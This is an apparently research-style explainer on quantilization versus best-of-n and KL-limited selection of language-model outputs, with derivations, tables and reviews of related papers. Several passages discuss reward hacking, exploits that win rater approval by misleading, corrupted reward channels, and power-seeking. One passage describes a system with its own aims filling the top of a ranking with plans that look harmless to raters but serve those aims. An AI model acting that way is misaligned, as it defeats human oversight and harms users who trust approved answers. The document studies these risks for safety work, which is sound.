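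Suppose, for example, that scores start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, so their average is 1.5. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold (t) | Share above it after the change | KL divergence (nats) | Highest density ratio | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 100 thousand | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 billion | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 trillion | 16.5 |

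The KL divergence falls almost to zero while the highest density ratio grows very large. A cap on the density ratio rules out all three policies. If no output can become more than 16 times as likely as under the base policy, the highest possible average is that of the top sixteenth of the base policy's outputs, which is 3.8 here, compared with 3.4 for best-of-16.

A density cap also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. Let ε be the rater's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rater's average absolute error on the winner is at most ε·n/√(2n−1), which is 2.9ε for 16 candidates and 22ε for 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also measured raters by this kind of error, and proved that best-of-n can lose quality once n passes a threshold. They also showed that some loss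 is unavoidable, because for any selection method there are cases with the same ε in which it falls short of a better policy by at least ε√C/4, where C is the better policy's average density ratio.

The mutual-information limit fails under heavy tails for much the same reason as the KL limit. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a rule that usually picks a candidate at random but picks the top scorer with probability proportional to 1/ln n. As n grows, the mutual information stays bounded, but the average selected score increases without bound.

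For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues studied scores that exceed t with a probability of roughly e^(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. They proved that the gain in average score grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that expression by 1.6 for bell-curve tails (θ = 2) and by 6.2 when θ is one half. They concluded that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for scores of this kind. Power-law tails are heavier still, and with the one in the table, best-of-1,000 raises the average score to 13.5.

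These results limit the score or its error, but none of them ensures that true quality rises. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a rule that picks at random among outputs that score above a threshold. This rule caps the density ratio at one over the share of outputs that pass. They assumed that the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does. Under that assumption, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

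Gui, Shao and colleagues proved the counterpart for best-of-n when quality has a fixed range and the error is independent of it. An extreme score can come from high quality or from a large error. With bell-curve error, the likelihood of larger errors falls so quickly that high quality is the better explanation, and the winner keeps improving as n grows. With heavy-tailed error, a huge error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality and the benefit of selection eventually disappears. Exponential tails lie in between, and quality levels off as n grows. For instance, if half of the base policy's answers are correct and the typical exponential error is as large as the score difference between a right and a wrong answer, best-of-n levels off at 73% correct.

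In simulations with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, quality peaked and then declined before n reached 512. With a much less heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still improving at that point, although the theory predicts that it would eventually decline too. When the error is heavy-tailed, a small cap on n can therefore keep most of the benefit of selection, but only if the cap is near the peak.

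It is unclear how often real raters have heavy-tailed error. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average score at a KL divergence of 13 nats, whereas the policies in their theorem gain a lot of score with little divergence. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found heavy-tailed scores when they attacked reward models with adversarial token sequences. Kwa and colleagues also note that their theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, not that reinforcement learning will find them.

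Gui, Shao and colleagues proved that best-of-n can do worse than a random choice even when errors follow a bell curve, which has light tails. This can happen when errors vary most among poor outputs, because those outputs then get the most extreme scores. They also saw it happen in simulation, in one case with a rater whose overall ranking accuracy was still 83%.

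## Quantilization: a random choice among the top-scoring outputs

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring candidate. A q-quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by score, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. At q = 1 it is identical to the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring output.

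Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*, as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents the rule as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor's base distribution could be, for instance, the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Strategies that no human would try then stay rare, even if they score highest on the AI's imperfect goal.

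### How to draw from a quantilizer

The exact definition places the base policy's outputs along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, with each output occupying a length equal to its base probability. The quantilizer picks a point uniformly at random from the last q of the line and returns the output at that point. Outputs wholly inside this section become 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and outputs wholly outside it never appear. If an output straddles the boundary, its probability is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1/q.

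Quantilization needs a rule for tied scores. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in ordering tied outputs arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead takes the probability left over after the higher-scoring outputs and shares it among the tied ones in proportion to their base probability. Suppose 4% of outputs get ten marks, 6% get nine, and q is 5%. Both rules make each ten-mark output 20 times as likely, which is the cap. The sharing rule makes each nine-mark output 3.3 times as likely. Under the arbitrary order, some nine-mark outputs become 20 times as likely and the others are never chosen.

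Nobody can list every output of a language model, but a developer can keep drawing until a candidate passes a score threshold. This rewind-and-repeat method, which Beirami and colleagues analysed, is a quantilizer whose q is the share of base-policy outputs that pass. It takes 1/q draws on average, so q = 1/16 takes an average of 16 draws, though about 1.6% of answers will need more than 64.

The threshold has to suit the prompt. If a developer uses the same threshold for every prompt, and only one output in 1,000 passes on a hard prompt, the density ratio for that prompt is 1,000 instead of 16. Beirami and colleagues provide a check that needs only the number of draws. If the Mth draw is the first to pass, the developer computes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1), which is zero when the first draw passes and 2.08 when the fifth does. The average of this sum over many answers is an unbiased estimate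 of the KL divergence, so a high average indicates that the threshold is selecting more strongly than the developer intended.

### The guarantee on harm

The quantilizer gives an output with base probability p a probability of at most p/q. Expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm. If no output's harm is negative, replacing every probability with p/q cannot lower this sum, and it makes the sum equal to 1/q times the base policy's expected harm. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, with at most 10 times the base distribution's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer, with at most 100 times.

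The proof requires harm to be zero or more, but makes no other assumption about what the harm is or how it relates to the score. Suppose half of the base policy's outputs each do 100 units of good, the other half each do 100 units of harm, and the rater misses both. If good counts as negative harm, the average harm is zero, and so is 1/q times the average. But if the rater scores the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 returns only harmful outputs. Taylor warned about this case, and according to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

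A developer can bound the effect of a rater's errors by counting only overrating. Each output's error is then the amount by which the rater overrates it, or zero if the rater underrates it. If this error averages k under the base policy, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer, so average true quality is at least the average score minus k/q. The drawback is that underrated outputs no longer offset overrated ones in k. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the bound is also uninformative unless k is well below q. For example, if overrating averages 0.1 under the base policy and q = 1/16, the bound allows it to average up to 1.6 under the quantilizer, which is more than the whole scale.

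### Why no rule under the same cap scores higher

Best-of-n also has a ratio cap, so the guarantee alone is no reason to prefer a quantilizer, but Taylor's optimality theorem is. Suppose a developer knows only that harm is never negative, and wants expected harm to be at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever form the harm takes. Then no rule that meets this condition has a higher average score than the q-quantilizer.

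If a rule makes one output r times as likely as before, and all of the harm comes from that output, the rule multiplies expected harm by r. So to limit the multiplication to 1/q for every possible kind of harm, a rule must not make any output more than 1/q times as likely as before.

Under that cap, each output can receive a probability of at most p/q, and the probabilities must sum to one. The rule with the highest average score is a quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the total reaches one. Any other allocation gives probability to a lower-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring output would raise the average.

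The theorem also counts against a common way of combining the two aims, which is to subtract a penalty for unusual outputs and then pick the single output with the best total. Carey points out that when there are very many possible actions, a rule that settles on one of them has no guaranteed minimum performance. If the base policy produces the chosen output once in a million draws, that output's density ratio is a million, even if the penalty looked sensible.

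Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and overrating averages 0.005. A quantilizer's average score is 1 − q/2, so its average true quality is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. This bound is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 0.90. Overrating averages about 0.005 if, for example, the top 0.5% of outputs by score are worthless. The quantilizer then returns a worthless output 5% of the time, and its average quality is 0.90. With the same fault, best-of-n has an average quality of at most 0.87, reached with 13 or 14 candidates, and best-of-1,000 returns a worthless output 99% of the time.

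### Compared with best-of-n

The table assumes, as in the derivation for best-of-n, that no output repeats and no scores tie.

| Rule | Mean percentile | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 96.9% | 16 | 2.77 | 16 on average |
| Best of 16 | 94.1% | 16 | 1.84 | 16 |
| Best of 31 | 96.9% | 31 | 2.47 | 31 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.16 | 92.0% | 6.3 | 1.84 | 6.3 on average |

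At a ratio cap of 16, the quantilizer has a higher mean percentile than best-of-n. Best-of-n needs 31 candidates to match it, which nearly doubles the cap. When both methods have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, best-of-n has the higher mean percentile, as the earlier comparison showed.

The reason is the shape of the two distributions. Under a ratio cap, the best shape is a step, which raises the probability of every output above a cut-off by the full allowed ratio and removes every output below it. Under a KL limit, the best shape is the exponentially tilted policy, which falls off gradually, and the best-of-n density n·uⁿ⁻¹ also falls off almost exponentially near the top. But Beirami and colleagues found that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more effectively for a given amount of computation.

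The choice depends on which risk worries the developer. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept its original capabilities, and best-of-n is the better choice for a developer worried about broad drift away from them. If the worry is a rare exploit that outscores everything else, both rules with a cap of 16 make it about 16 times as likely, so the quantilizer's higher mean percentile comes with no extra risk of the exploit.

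The quantilizer is worse for some exploits, though. An exploit that scores at the 95th percentile becomes 16 times as likely under the quantilizer and 7.4 times as likely under best-of-16. If flawed answers make up the top sixteenth of the base policy's outputs by rater score, the quantilizer always returns a flawed answer, while best-of-16 does so 64% of the time. Best-of-16 is also less affected by ordinary rating noise. If all candidates are equally good and the rating errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected error of the selected output is 1.97σ for the quantilizer and 1.77σ for best-of-16.

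### Picking at random from the top k of m candidates

A developer can avoid thresholds by drawing m candidates and picking one uniformly at random from the k with the highest scores. With k = 1, this is best-of-m. As m and k grow with k/m fixed, the rule approaches a quantilizer with q = k/m.

The ratio cap is m/k. An output with base probability p appears mp times on average in a pool of m, and each appearance is chosen with probability at most 1/k, so the output's chance of being chosen is at most mp/k. This holds for any rater, even when outputs repeat or scores tie.

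When outputs are distinct, m/k is the smallest cap that holds. A candidate at percentile u reaches the top k if at most k−1 of the other m−1 candidates score higher, so its density ratio is m/k times the probability of that event. At u = 1, no other candidate can score higher, so the probability is 1 and the ratio is exactly m/k. When k = 1, all the others must score lower, which has probability uᵐ⁻¹, and the formula reduces to the one for best-of-n.

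The mean percentile is 1 − (k+1)/(2(m+1)), because the jth-highest of m candidates has a mean percentile of 1 − j/(m+1). The next table compares three rules with a cap of 16. Its last column covers the earlier example of a flaw that occupies the top sixteenth of the ranking.

| Rule | Mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning the common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 64% |
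| Random from the top 4 of 64 | 96.2% | 2.31 | 81% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 96.9% | 2.77 | 100% |

Choosing at random from the top 4 of 64 outputs gets most of the way to the quantilizer's mean percentile, but takes four times as many samples as best-of-16. Choosing from the top 16 of 256 adds only half a percentile point. With the top 4 of 64, the cutoff is soft because a pool can happen to contain few high-scoring outputs. An output at the 90th percentile, which the exact quantilizer would never return, is still 1.8 times as likely as under the base policy. Soft best-of-n softens the choice differently, by giving every candidate some chance of being chosen, which rises with its score.

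The rater scores 64 candidates here, but the cap is 16 because the rater's scores don't determine which of the four finalists is chosen. If a person picks the best of the four instead of leaving the choice to chance, the screened-out candidates count again and the cap returns to 64.

### When quantilizing has the best guarantee

Taylor's theorem covers hidden harm that is never negative. Carey asked what happens under other assumptions. In his framework, an action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the AI system can see, and a hidden part, which it can't. The system also has human demonstrations, and all it knows about the hidden part is that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k. On this view, a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it. The demonstrations serve as the base policy, and imitation means sampling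 from them unchanged.

| Hidden part of each action's value | Best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most c, harm unlimited | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average reward − k/q − c(1−q)/q |
| Harm at most c, benefit unlimited | Maximize or imitate | Highest reward − c, or demonstrators' average reward − k |
| No limit on either | Imitate | Demonstrators' average reward − k |

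The first row with c = 0 is Taylor's result. A positive c weakens it quickly, since at q = 1/16 the guaranteed performance falls by 15c. Hidden benefits in some demonstrations may have been offsetting hidden harm in others, and the quantilizer can keep the harm while discarding the benefits.

In the second row, no action's hidden harm can exceed c, so a system that departs from the demonstrations may as well take the action with the highest reward. Carey's proof shows that every strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the guarantees for maximizing and imitating, so no quantilizer's guarantee can beat the better of those two. In the third row, any departure from imitation is unsafe because it makes some action more common and another rarer. The action that becomes more common may hide an enormous harm, and the demonstrations would still have looked fine on average if the other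 action had an equally enormous benefit that balanced it.

Raters of language models mostly fall between these cases, because a quality scale has both a top and a bottom. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 1, the rater only overrates, by at most 1 and by an average of 0.005 under the base policy. Quantilizing then guarantees an expected quality of 0.90, imitating guarantees 0.495, and maximizing guarantees nothing. This advantage depends on overrating being rare under the base policy, which is harder for a developer to judge when the score is a person's approval.

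### Three games with misleading scores

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games whose visible reward only approximated the true one. In each, a maximizer learned from the visible reward by reinforcement learning, an imitator learned to copy all the human demonstrations, and quantilizers, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01, learned to copy only those with the highest visible reward.

| Game | Visible reward | True aim | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers against the imitator |
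|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

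The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results by reporting that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", since the imitator was one of those baselines. In practice it is the most important one, because a developer who can quantilize can always imitate instead.

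The pattern of results doesn't fit the theory well either. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because the hidden part of its true reward was a penalty and could never be positive. The quantilizers did poorly there. They did best in Hopper, which had no guarantee, but where people who leaned further forward also tended to move better. Selecting on the visible reward helps when it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, which a worst-case theorem doesn't take into account.

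Part of the gap may come from training. Carey notes that the quantilizers were trained on only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. The samples contained 901 demonstrations in Mountain Car, 3,835 in Hopper and 380 in Video Pinball, so the top 1% was only about 38 demonstrations in Hopper and about four in Video Pinball. A trained copy can also do things that no demonstrator did, in which case the 1/q limit no longer applies.

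A rule that selects finished outputs does not have this problem, because it returns something the base policy wrote. Sampling and a scorer are enough to quantilize a language model's answers, so *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, is too pessimistic about this case when it describes quantilizers as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design someone could build. That description is fairer for an agent that has to learn the behaviour itself. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

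### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with a short output?

According to one objection to quantilizers, a maximizer that can choose any strategy it can write down in n bits scores as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ, up to a fixed number of extra bits. People who worry about powerful AI already doubt that restricting a maximizer's output would make it safe, so by this argument they should doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

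The quantilizer does at least as well when the base distribution favours short strategies, so that any n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ for some constant c. The best n-bit strategy then makes up at least that share of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ returns either this strategy or one that scores at least as high.

For the other direction, a pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Describing that strategy takes about n bits for its position in the list, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the lookup instruction. The maximizer can therefore specify a strategy as good as the quantilizer's, and it will specify a better one if it finds one.

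For selection among a model's outputs, best-of-n uses less than one bit more than a quantilizer with the same mean percentile. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 corresponds to four bits. Best-of-31 has the same mean percentile but uses 4.95 bits, because it is a maximizer that picks one entry from a list of 31.

The argument does show that quantilizing is not safe over every base distribution. If the base distribution is random motor commands for a robot, almost every sample is useless twitching, and the quantilizer gets something done only if q is tiny. At q = 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, it has as much freedom as a maximizer that writes a thousand-bit program, and the guarantee allows expected harm up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the base distribution.

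This argument is much weaker when the base policy already does the task fairly well. A developer can then use q = 1/16, and the equivalent maximizer has four or five bits with which to pick from a list of ordinary answers. Those bits are too few to specify a harmful plan, so they can only select one that is already on the list, and the base policy determines how often that happens. The constant c is also no longer small. If a strategy takes ten bits to describe but the base policy writes it once in a billion draws (about 30 bits), then c is about 20, and the quantilizer needs a q of one in a billion to be sure of doing as well.

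Equal scores can also come with different risks. A maximizer with a fixed list returns the same entry every time, so if the list contains a high-scoring exploit, every user receives it. The limit on the density ratio holds only if the developer draws a fresh list for each answer.

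## Quantilization when the score is human approval

When people do the scoring, the hidden harm in Taylor's theorem comes from outputs that win approval by misleading the rater. Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A correct answer warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, while a persuasive false answer says low doses are fine and cites an invented trial. The rater has no medical training. A quantilizer ranks the possible answers by the rater's approval and returns one at random from the top sixteenth.

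### The premises, tested on a medical answer

The theorem assumes that harm has a known minimum of zero. This holds if harm means only the damage done by false answers, but that definition leaves out true answers that people dislike. For example, a rater may mark down a correct warning about bleeding because it is unwelcome to someone with a headache. If every correct warning scores below the top sixteenth, the quantilizer never returns one, and the guarantee doesn't cover this loss. To cover it, a developer has to allow for hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and Carey's analysis shows how quickly that weakens the guarantee.

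The base policy also has to mislead rarely. If it writes the false answer once in 1,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 returns it at most 1.6% of the time. At one in 50 the limit is 32%, and at one in 16 there is no limit. The rater can't measure this rate, because the false answers are the ones that fool the rater. A pharmacist could check a sample, but finding no falsehoods in 300 answers would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. The quantilizer could then still return the false answer up to about 16% of the time.

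Finally, approval has to carry some information about quality, or the developer takes on extra risk without any benefit. A strong correlation between approval and quality under the base policy is not enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose numbers fit the medical question well. The base policy produces a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a "hack" (0.4) the remaining 2%. The score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the hack has a lot of, so the outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The hack gets the highest score even though score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 under the base policy.

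| Rule | Average score | Chance of the hack | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.55 | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 0.62 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 0.62 | 8% | 0.86 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 0.63 | 32% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/50, or maximizer | 0.64 | 100% | 0.40 |

A mild quantilizer does very well here, but by q = 1/16 the entire quality gain has disappeared, even though the average score has kept rising. Demski and Garrabrant describe the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk.

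### A score that is wrong in some states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent moves between states and observes a reward in each. In most states the observed reward is the true one, but in corrupt states it is not. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The causes they list include software bugs and someone deceiving the supervisor.

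Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well in the worst case. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. In the medical case, the system cannot tell from approval alone whether raters overrate reassurance or warnings.

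Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that at most a fraction f of states are corrupt and that good states are common, with at least half of all states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a maximizer can have almost the worst possible regret, meaning the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows which states are corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it still settles on a single state that may be corrupt.

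The quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of states pass this threshold, and at most a fraction f of all states are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − δ). In a non-corrupt state, the agent gets a true reward of at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ·(1 − f/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)².

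| Corrupt states (f) | Best threshold (δ) | Chance of a corrupt state, at most | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

Random choice helps because a maximizer goes to corrupt states with inflated rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if corruption were unrelated to the agent's preferences.

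What the agent randomizes over also matters. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state, and all the others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Methods that randomize over actions end up in the corrupt state nearly every time, whereas a quantilizer that chooses between the two states does so half the time. A quantilizer over a language model's answers is closer to randomizing over actions. It samples wordings, so if the base policy has a thousand ways to word the claim that ibuprofen is fine, their probabilities add up.

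Everitt and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and ordinary tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a maximizer) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
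| Q-learning with softmax randomness | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An even choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilizers come close to these averages with two or four goal tiles. With one, they fall well short, especially at the strictest threshold, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. Results varied a lot between runs because each run depends heavily on which tile the agent picks. The regret bound doesn't cover this grid because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1.

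"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" recommends quantilization mainly where nobody can cross-check the score. Cross-checking works if at most k states are corrupt and the agent can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. The agent can then work out the true rewards by trusting the safe state or taking a majority vote. This method suits faulty sensors, which fail in particular places. It suits approval less well because lay raters share biases, though a pharmacist's verdict would be a real cross-check on the warfarin answer.

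### When misleading answers crowd the top

Choosing randomly among the top answers doesn't help if most of them mislead. If persuasive falsehoods make up 5% of the base policy's answers and outscore everything else, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 returns one 80% of the time. Raising q to 1/2 reduces this to 10%, but the quantilizer then also returns many mediocre answers. In the worst case, only misleading answers score highly. No value of q fixes this, so the developer needs a better score.

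A variant of quantilization picks among all outputs that score within some margin of the best, instead of among a fixed top fraction. This keeps out mediocre answers when good ones are plentiful, but it does worse when an exploit scores well above every honest answer. If a false answer scores 9.8 and no honest answer scores above 8.5, a margin of one point leaves only the false answer, however rarely the base policy writes it.

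There is reason to expect crowding when the system knows much more than its rater. Chess engines far outplay people, and a person may have misjudged many of the moves that both they and an engine rate highly. In chess these surprises are pleasant, but a system with its own aims could cause unpleasant ones by filling the top of the ranking with plans that look harmless to the rater but all serve those aims.

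One reply is that the base policy limits this. If the candidates come from a person's own behaviour, and the probability of that person stumbling into such a plan is far below q, the quantilizer will rarely choose it. This is a good reply in that case, but it is much weaker when the system under suspicion writes the candidates itself, as a language model does in best-of-n.

Another reply is to score each short step by the user's evaluation at the end of that step, so that the system doesn't select for any distant goal. This approach depends heavily on those evaluations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a related method that rewards plans a trusted overseer approves, but acknowledges that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

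### A base policy that is itself learned

Developers use a model that imitates people in place of human behaviour itself, and the model can behave differently from people in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence from the imitator. If a person never does a certain thing but the imitator assigns it a small probability, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has infinite KL divergence from the person, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

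Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some event first happens, and from then on does whatever maximizes the score. Until the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so earlier data can't count against it. The imitator must therefore give it some weight, and more if the event and the score are simple to describe. After the event, a policy can reach a near-maximal score with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on the length of those descriptions and not on how long the policy runs.

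More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this number falls extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the base model wrote the student's, and the score measured how positive the student sounded. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because continuing the silence added little once it had begun. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as a model rater, preferred the base model's teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

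The experiment does not test the claim that near-maximal policies tend to be simple, because silence, which scored well, is simple for reasons unrelated to the score. Ten nats is also a loose limit for answer selection. It corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000, whereas one with q = 1/16 never exceeds 2.77 nats.

A quantilizer's risk depends on how often its base policy gives misleading answers, a rate the developer may have measured on familiar questions. Suppose a user asks about a drug that came out after the model's training data ends. The base policy might confidently invent a dosage in 5% of draws, even if it writes falsehoods about familiar drugs in only 0.1%. At q = 1/16, the upper limit on the quantilizer's rate of false answers then rises from 1.6% to 80%, and the developer can't detect the change from the approval scores.

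Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any limit relative to the imitator, including a cap on the density ratio, then also holds relative to the person. Requests for help become rarer over time. In 2024, however, they had no practical way to build such an imitator and could not test it, and they expected the method to hold back very capable systems.

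### Whether quantilizers still seek power

Some researchers argue that AI systems with many different goals would tend to keep their options open, avoid shutdown and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli proved that this tendency does not depend on maximizing. Their simplest example is Pac-Man with three possible outcomes, which are dying at once, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. If the outcomes have different values, they can be ranked in six ways, and survival is best in four of them. They showed that satisficers, best-of-k and quantilizers all have the same bias towards the larger set of outcomes.

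For quantilizers, the proof assumes that the base distribution is uniform over outcomes. At q = 1, the values don't affect the quantilizer's choice, but it still survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Part of the tendency therefore comes from the base distribution. A base policy that resembles human behaviour is far from uniform. If it produces a power-seeking plan once in 100,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 returns one at most 16 times in 100,000.

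The theorem also concerns the proportion of possible goals that lead to power-seeking, so it does not predict what a system will do with a particular goal. If the goal is approval, raters will mark down plans that openly seek power, so the concern is plans whose purpose the rater misses. The theorem does rule out the idea that optimizing less removes the tendency to seek power regardless of the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are less worrying for systems whose choices respond to the value of immediate actions rather than final outcomes, though such systems would also be less useful.

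### Letting the system improve its own rater

If the base policy and the score are the weak points, a system might help improve both. Demski sketches a way to do this in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. People supply an initial safe distribution over question-answering systems and an initial rule for scoring them, and a quantilizer selects from that distribution. The developer then draws two of the resulting systems independently, asks one for a better safe distribution and the other for a better scoring rule, and quantilizes again. This repeats until another round changes nothing. Later scoring rules are supposed to interpret human feedback more intelligently, for instance by detecting when a rater was fooled, but the literal feedback still controls the first round.

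Demski raises serious objections to his own proposal. Each round may raise the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1/q, so after many rounds the guarantee is worthless unless the systems' ability to spot catastrophes improves faster than the risk accumulates. Random choice can also pick a poor scoring rule, which the next round then uses to select systems, and nothing corrects the error.

Demski's other worry is about the safe distribution. For every system that fits the human feedback and has the intended values, there may be many equally coherent systems with different values. Catastrophic systems could then make up more than a fraction q of the distribution, in which case the 1/q limit gives no protection. Suggested repairs include sampling only small changes to the current system and requiring each new system to have, say, half the estimated chance of catastrophe. But the current system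 makes that estimate, and a single bad estimate can itself be catastrophic. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project.

### Is a KL penalty a form of quantilization?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also starts from a base policy and limits how far optimizing the score can move the policy away from it. On one view, developers have therefore been quantilizing without intending to, since they adopted the penalty mainly to keep outputs from turning into nonsense.

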